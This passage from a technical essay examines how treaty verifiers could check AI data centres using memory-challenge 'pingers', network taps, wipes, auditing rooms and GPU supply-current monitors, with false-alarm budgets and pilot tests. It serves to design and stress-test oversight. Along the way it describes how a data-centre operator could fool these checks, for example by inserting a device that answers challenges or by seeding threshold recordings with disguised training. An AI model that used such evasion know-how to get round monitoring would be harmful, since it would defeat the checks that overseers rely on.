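The verifier can remotely detect lasting interference with the device's clock, because if the clock runs 1% slow, each hourly report falls another 36 seconds behind schedule. The agreement would have to limit how long the operator may hold reports. Otherwise, the operator could hide this drift by holding the first reports for a long time and gradually shortening the hold. Interference that lasts only as long as a test is harder to detect. A second clock of a different type would help, because heat and voltage would affect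 it differently.

### Checking the answers in an isolated room

The commitment for a batch can be the top hash of a Merkle tree over all its questions, answers and times. The operator keeps the records for the later audit. In Cankaya's design, the auditing room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The same setup could be used to check pings.

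1. The verifier sends in the numbers of the chosen pings over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser.
2. The operator supplies the record of each ping, the block of data it asked about and the hashes that connect both to the earlier commitments. Splitters give every computer the same input.
3. Each computer checks the answer against the declared data and confirms that the record belongs to the batch.
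4. The computers compare their results. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room, and both sides receive a copy.

If the operator can't produce a record that matches its commitment, it fails the test. If the record matches but the answer is wrong, the parties investigate. If the computers disagree, they send no verdict out of the room, and the disagreement triggers a separate investigation.

Pings are much easier to check than the AI workloads Cankaya designed the room for. His computers must rerun parts of the operator's models, so they need accelerators and the full weights. With 64-byte blocks, checking a ping takes only about 50 hashes. An ordinary processor can check a sample of 300 pings in a fraction of a second, so three small machines would be enough. Checking that sample exposes only about 19 kilobytes of the operator's data to the verifier's computer.

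The commitments might also reveal information, because the verifier can guess the data behind a hash and test the guess. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* warns that if each hash covered a single token (a word or part of a word) of a model's answer, the verifier would have only about 200,000 possibilities to try. It estimates that one specialised chip could identify any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. It proposes hashing more data at once. A pinger that sends one commitment for 10,000 answers already does this, so the verifier would have to guess all 10,000 correctly.

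*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes combining a data centre that both sides have verified with narrow-purpose verification hardware in the monitored data centres. According to the paper, this is possible within a few years if the parties make a serious effort. With Cankaya's separate computers, the two sides do not have to trust the same machine. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* lists three ways to check a calculation: the operator repeats it in an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier repeats it in one that the operator controls, or the operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

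Zero-knowledge proofs for AI models still take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Proving that 50 hashes are correct should take far less, so pings may be a good place to start using these proofs.

### Duplicate devices and guards

A second device can make reports harder to forge, even if it sends no questions of its own. It can listen through a splitter, time the same answers with its own clock and calculate its own commitment. To falsify a report, an operator then has to compromise both devices at once, in the same way.

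Cankaya stresses that duplicates help only if they don't share the same weaknesses, so they should come from different suppliers and have as little circuitry and code in common as possible. Two taps can compare hashes bit for bit, but two clocks never measure exactly the same time, so two pingers have to check that their times match within an agreed tolerance before they settle on one record to hash. Cankaya leaves open what kind of alarm channel would be secure enough to report a disagreement between such devices.

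None of this works without physical protection, because the operator could cut the challenge cable and insert a small computer that holds a copy of the filler. This computer could answer every challenge on time while the server's memory stayed empty. The pinger's electronics would still work correctly, and the splitters would show normal traffic.

Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the cables, the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Other sensors would detect suspicious radio and sound signals. Inspectors from both sides would also examine randomly chosen splitters, and could replace one and take the original to a laboratory. The operator may worry that the verifier has bribed or planted an inspector, so Cankaya suggests teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch each other.

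The pinger also needs electricity from the operator's building, and the power cable is another possible route for hidden signals. Cankaya lists secure installation and power supply as open questions even for taps.

### How far the work has come

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Its designers tested their ideas in a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a single data-centre link typically carries 100 gigabits. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, using one AI server, an FPGA-based gateway and one server for the checks. Most of the parts already exist. For example, the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic.

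A pinger could reuse such a test setup and would need much less hashing, but its designers would also have to prove that its timing is accurate. Pingers would probably cost more to deploy than network taps, because they may have to go on every server or group of accelerators. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that putting taps on a data centre's outside links would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's upfront cost.

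Installing and guarding the device may take longer than building its electronics. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a status review by Amodo Design found good progress on the algorithms for checking AI workloads, but rated reporting to the verifier, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security as not on track.

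## Running challenges alongside ordinary work

A verifier can run challenges in two ways. In a wipe, the server stops work, overwrites its memory with filler data, responds to challenges about that data and then reloads the permitted model. This covers nearly all the memory. In a live challenge, the server keeps serving users with little disruption and responds to occasional challenges about data that the operator has declared. This method covers only data that both sides can determine in advance.

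### What a live challenge can cover

Model weights are easy to challenge because they don't change while a model serves users. The operator commits to them once, and the same commitment works for months on every server that runs the model. Answering 10,000 questions, each about a 64-byte piece of the weights, requires reading only 640 kilobytes.

The working data is much harder to check. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. For Llama 3.3 70B, these take up about 0.33 MB per token. A server that handles 10,000 tokens per second therefore writes about 3.3 GB of new data every second, and it deletes old data as conversations end. Any commitment to this data would be out of date almost immediately. The verifier also can't work out the right answers in advance, because they depend on what users type.

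A reader of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggested in a comment that checking for the registered weights might be enough, because they would leave too little memory for training. That depends on the server. In a server with eight 192 GB accelerators, one copy of Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 GB of the 1,536 GB of memory, or 9%. If training takes 16 bytes per weight, the remaining memory is enough to train a model with about 87 billion weights, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results.

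The parties could limit the working data to a fixed area and put filler in the rest. With 400 GB for working data, this server could hold about 1.2 million tokens of conversation at a time, and the pinger could challenge the other 74% of the memory while the model runs. The operator would give up almost 1,000 GB it might have used for more conversations. The operator could still stop serving users and train a smaller model in the 400 GB, but a network tap would record the drop in traffic.

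The verifier could also check the working area by recomputation, though nobody appears to have tried this. Cankaya assumes that rerunning declared work can explain snapshots of a server's memory as well as its network traffic. The pinger would ask for the hash of a random block of working data, and computers in the auditing room would later recreate that block from the recorded conversation. The operator could hide very little in this data, since each token carries about two bytes of information but determines 0.33 MB of it. However, the recomputation would have to match bit for bit, and the server would have to keep the block unchanged while it answered.

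### Amodo Design's wipe experiments

The best figures for wipes come from Amodo Design's experiments, which samdorey describes. The experiments used a server with Nvidia H200 NVL accelerators and a 32-core AMD processor. The server calculates its own filler in 32-byte pieces built from earlier hashes.

Some pieces would be quick to recalculate, so the program uses them only as intermediate steps and then discards them. Filling 130 GiB takes 4.4 billion pieces, but to produce them the server has to compute about 9.1 trillion hashes, more than 2,000 for each piece it keeps. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes per second, that would take about 61 hours.

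The engineers shortened this by dividing the memory into many small sections, each with its own set of hashes. By the post's scaling rule, smaller sections need only about a quarter as many hashes per piece, and the processor can work on many sections at once. Scaling up the measured times gives an estimate of 2,565 seconds (about 43 minutes) for the combined host memory and HBM of a GB200 compute tray.

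Disks are much slower to fill. The engineers filled a 1 TB drive advertised to write at 4,000 MB per second. After about 12 GiB, the speed dropped to between 70 and 180 MiB per second, and filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At the average speed of 160 MiB per second, filling the 15 TB in a GB200 system would take about 25 hours, which is the basis for the post's estimate of more than 24 hours.

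Both GB200 figures are extrapolations. The disk estimate assumes that one drive's speed applies to all 15 TB. If the server wrote to eight drives at once, it would take about three hours at the same speed per drive. Server drives also tend to sustain their write speed better. The 43-minute figure comes from different processors than those in a GB200 and leaves out the questions that follow, which the engineers have not yet timed. Amodo Design has already corrected its wipe times once, because the original calculation left out part of the rule about which pieces are safe to keep.

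The verifier could also send the filler over the network. samdorey estimates that this would take two to three hours for a rack with 500 TB over a link of 400 gigabits per second. Most of the 500 TB is disk space, and filling only the 1.7 TB of HBM and host memory in one GB200 tray would take 34 seconds over the same link, or about ten minutes for a rack of 18 trays. Sending the filler seems the better method if the disks are elsewhere, but the verifier would need a machine in the building that generates 50 GB of random data per second, far more than a pinger can generate.

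Amodo Design plans to study data centres that keep storage apart from the compute trays, as well as partial wipes, which cover one piece of a system at a time. Hidden data can survive a partial wipe by moving into the section just freed. To prevent this, the operator would have to load declared weights into each finished section, so that the pinger could keep challenging it while the next section was filling.

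### Lost working time

Besides filling its memory, the server has to finish its current conversations, start a minimal operating system, respond to the challenges, and reload its usual software and the model. If these other steps take 17 minutes, the whole interruption lasts an hour when the wipe excludes the disks and about 25 hours when it includes them. The share of working time lost is the length of the interruption divided by the average time from one wipe to the next.

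The right schedule also depends on how much data an operator can bring in between wipes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers limiting each rack's traffic to 100 kilobytes per second, which is roughly enough for text. The last column of the table uses that limit.

| Schedule | Time lost without disks | Time lost with disks | Data that could enter a rack between wipes |
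|---|---|---|---|
| Every five minutes | Impossible | Impossible | 30 MB |
| Daily | 4.2% | Impossible | 8.6 GB |
| Weekly | 0.6% | 15% | 60 GB |
| Random, every 30 days on average | 0.14% | 3.5% | 260 GB on average |

In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, daily wipes without disks would keep about 4,200 idle at any time, worth about $167 million at the $40,000 per accelerator assumed earlier. Weekly wipes would idle about 600, worth $24 million. If lost time counts as a cost, weekly wipes would use more than half of the 1% that Cankaya would ideally spend on verification.

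The operator can wipe groups of accelerators in turn, so users need not notice the wipes. If each of 348 pods were wiped for one hour a day, about 15 would be out of service at any moment.

A random schedule is no more burdensome than a regular one with the same number of wipes, and it is harder to prepare for. If every server has a 1 in 30 chance of being wiped each day, a hidden job that has to stay on one server for 90 days has a 95% chance of losing its data at least once. On a fixed schedule, the operator could copy the data out before each wipe and bring it back later. Any notice of a wipe also has to be too short for the operator to do this. At 100 kilobytes per second, moving 1 GB out of a rack takes almost three hours, so a few minutes' notice would be harmless. But over an unrestricted link of 50 GB per second, moving 1 TB takes only 20 seconds, so inspectors would have to disconnect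 the server before announcing the wipe.

Wipes destroy hidden data without exposing it, which limits their value as a deterrent. An operator that obeys a wipe order passes, no matter what was in memory before. A surprise live challenge can catch an operator that has deleted filler or weights to make room for something else. Frequent live challenges with a wipe every week or month would therefore make more sense than frequent wipes alone.

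### How much coverage is enough

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three levels of checking, and its author would expect any one of them to slow training substantially with current methods:

- The verifier accounts for more than 95% of computation or memory.
- Wipes take place every few minutes.
- The verifier recomputes outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.

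The 95% figure comes from the essay's guess that a country could probably keep about 5% of its computing in secret data centres. Intelligence agencies have historically estimated hidden assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error within 15%. A country with that much secret computing would gain little from another 5% on monitored accelerators.

Frequent wipes are meant to disrupt hidden training runs, which have to keep sending new versions of the model to the servers that generate their practice attempts. At 100 kilobytes per second, even a 3 GB component takes about eight hours to arrive. A wipe every few hours would stop that, so the interval of a few minutes is for stopping much smaller components. But this schedule is impossible if each wipe interrupts work for an hour. Even if the verifier streamed the filler in 34 seconds, wiping every five minutes would take up 11% of working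 time, not counting the time the server needs to reload its data.

Under the 0.01% limit, only one in every 10,000 practice attempts would fit through the leak, so an operator would have to throw away the rest. In one experiment the essay cites, learning suffered even when the developers kept one attempt in 16.

Accounting for 95% of the computation seems to suit a pinger best. In the essay's version, the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work, measures how much time and memory it needs, and compares the total with what the servers could have done. But an inference service often has spare capacity. If declared work accounts for only 60% of capacity, the other 40% might be idle or doing forbidden work. A pinger could narrow this gap by sending computing challenges to idle accelerators. If these took up another 36%, the verifier could account for 96%. The operator would pay for the extra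 electricity, and its accelerators would take a moment to switch back when users returned.

Accounting for 95% of the memory would give much weaker assurance than accounting for 95% of the computation. In a group of 100 accelerators with 192 GB each, the remaining 5% of memory is 960 GB. That is enough to train a model with about 60 billion weights, and the training could use every processor in the group. The essay's argument about secret data centres supports the 95% threshold only for computation, so a verifier that relies on memory alone would have to account for far more than 95% of it.

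When the essay appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of the three thresholds, though a later note in the text calls proof of memory and recomputation of outputs "probably workable". The essay also promised a post on proof of work and proof of memory, but that post does not seem to have been published. The closest published work, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, is older than the essay, and its practical protocol covers only a machine that is supposed to be idle.

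### If every output is checked

One could object that memory contents don't matter as long as the verifier checks everything that leaves the servers, since a secretly trained model is useless if neither it nor its answers can get out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also argues that if the operator can reproduce enough of its recorded traffic from declared work, the cluster would have had little time or spare resources for anything else.

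The objection would be right if checks were perfect, but current checks leave gaps because recomputed answers don't always match the originals exactly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that an operator could alter about 1% of the output in current prototypes without raising suspicion. For a rack that outputs 100 kilobytes per second, that is 1 kilobyte per second, or about 86 MB a day. The gateway study's estimate of 40 megabits per second for 200,000 GPUs is roughly consistent with this, at 2.5 kilobytes per second for a rack of 100. Radio signals or power cables could carry some more data out.

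Hidden data can build up inside the servers and leave slowly through such gaps. Pingers and wipes limit how much data can accumulate and how much room there is to process it. They serve as a backup to the checks on outputs, so they become less valuable as those checks improve. With leaks of 0.01%, less than a megabyte a day would escape from each rack, and a pinger might not be worth installing for this purpose.

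The argument about free resources works only if the declared work nearly fills the cluster. If an inference service is idle half the night, for example, recomputation alone can't show what the accelerators were doing during those hours.

### Watching the supply current instead

A passive sensor would not interrupt work at all. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around a supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. The verifier first records the current during the operator's declared work. A statistical model fitted only to those recordings then scores each five-second stretch of current by how much it differs from the declared work. An alarm starts when three of five successive stretches, taken a second apart, score too high.

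The model flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, such as by running it as a second program beside the declared inference. In a day-long test, Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training between stretches of inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds of the burst starting.

The current probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idling and only about half an hour was inference. The data don't exclude a rate of six false alarms per hour during inference. Even one per 8.8 hours would add up to about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 accelerators. The earlier figure of nine a year for pingers isn't a fair comparison yet, because it was calculated by assuming independent delays. Still, a current probe clearly needs a much lower false alarm rate to be usable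 at this scale.

The recordings of declared work are the weak point. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which is at least an obvious failure. But when he used idling to set the alarm threshold without including it in the fitted model, the monitor never raised an alarm and missed all 188 bursts. An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose. Adding 18 stretches of training, about 90 seconds in all, to the recordings that set the threshold was enough to hide the best-disguised training completely.

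The study used one small model on one accelerator, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. A current probe also can't show what is in memory, and Kimpson and colleagues note that a power meter alone can't confirm that the declared work ran. But both devices keep measuring between challenges. A pinger and a current probe would work well together as long as the recordings include the challenges. Otherwise, every ping could set off the current alarm.

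### What follows an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm with an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation without implying a violation. An alarm from a pinger should be treated the same way. If hourly tests produce nine false alarms a year, and the operator cheats in a detectable way once in ten years, only about one alarm in 90 is real. If tests run every minute and produce 500 false alarms a year, only about one in 5,000 is real.

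A commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the forum version of Cankaya's paper, argues that this can't be left to diplomats, because the false alarm rate is a property of the detector and limits what any later procedure can establish. Cankaya doesn't specify what an investigation should involve, which he considers partly a political question. He asks for tests beforehand to find the typical false alarms and their causes, and for an agreed series of steps that always ends with a finding of either error or malice. For a pinger, the steps could be as follows.

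1. **Repeat the challenge.** The pinger immediately sends a larger batch of new questions to the same server and to others on the same switch. If they are all late, the network is the likely cause. The server stays switched on, because cutting the power would erase its memory. A pass on the second attempt doesn't clear the operator, which may have put the missing data back in the meantime.
2. **Swap the device.** Inspectors exchange the pinger with one from another server. If the late answers move with the pinger, it is probably faulty. If they stay with the server, the cause is there or in its cabling.
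3. **Inspect the server.** Inspectors trace the cables and look for undeclared parts. They can move an accelerator to another server to see whether the errors follow it, as they would with a faulty memory chip. The auditing room examines the full list of response times and the recorded answers.
4. **Attribute the cause.** Within a fixed period, the parties record a fault in the pinger, a fault in the server, a violation, or no explanation.

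Some alarms will remain unexplained, whatever the parties agree. To keep an operator from using them to cover up cheating, the agreement should set a yearly limit on unexplained alarms, much like the fault budget for the auditing room. If an honest data centre averages nine a year and the alarms are independent, it would have 20 or more in only about one year in 900. With a limit of 19, a cheater could still cause roughly ten extra unexplained alarms a year, which may be too many if each one hides something valuable. Tracing more alarms to their causes would lower the average and allow a stricter limit.

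### Acceptance tests for a pilot

No pilot of a pinger exists yet, but two test sites could host one. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is building a pilot on a rack of H200s, using network taps and DiFR, a method of checking a model's answers by recomputing them. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment. The red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

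The parties would have to agree on the pass marks. The ones in the table are suggestions based on the figures used so far.

| Test | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|
| Experimenters move 1% of the declared data to another server | The pinger detects it in 299 trials out of 299 |
| 72 accelerators do honest work at full load for 30 days, with one batch of pings a minute each | No false alarms |
| Live challenges run while the model serves users | Answers to users slow down by less than 1% |
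| A tray goes through a complete wipe without disks | It is back at work within an hour, with no more than 2 GB uncovered |
| Experimenters secretly stage faults and violations | Investigators identify at least 19 of 20 correctly |
| The operator's experts test a deliberately rigged pinger | No more than 24 bits a day leave the building |

Detecting 299 out of 299 staged violations would show with 95% confidence that the pinger catches at least 99% of such violations. The trials should include the hardest cases, such as a network card that forwards challenges directly to a second server. In Kimpson's study, a monitor with a corrupted threshold still flagged more than 99% of openly run training but missed disguised training, so easy trials can make a broken detector look sound. For the same reason, staged violations should continue after installation, at times only the verifier knows.

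False alarms are the hardest thing to test. The 30-day trial covers about 3.1 million batches. If none of them causes a false alarm, the verifier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in a million. But a rate just below that limit would still produce more than 800 false alarms a year in the earlier example, which has 876 million batches a year. To confirm a rate of one in 100 million directly, the pilot would have to run about 100 times as many batches. A small pilot will instead have to estimate the rate from the pattern of honest response times, including how often delays come in bursts, and then check that estimate during the first months in a full-size data centre.

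The memory exhaustion protocol allows running time and memory to double. That may be tolerable in an experiment, but an operator with paying customers is unlikely to agree to it. The red team should be free to change its methods after each round, because neither Kimpson's monitor nor Amodo Design's wipes have yet faced an opponent who learns from failed attempts.
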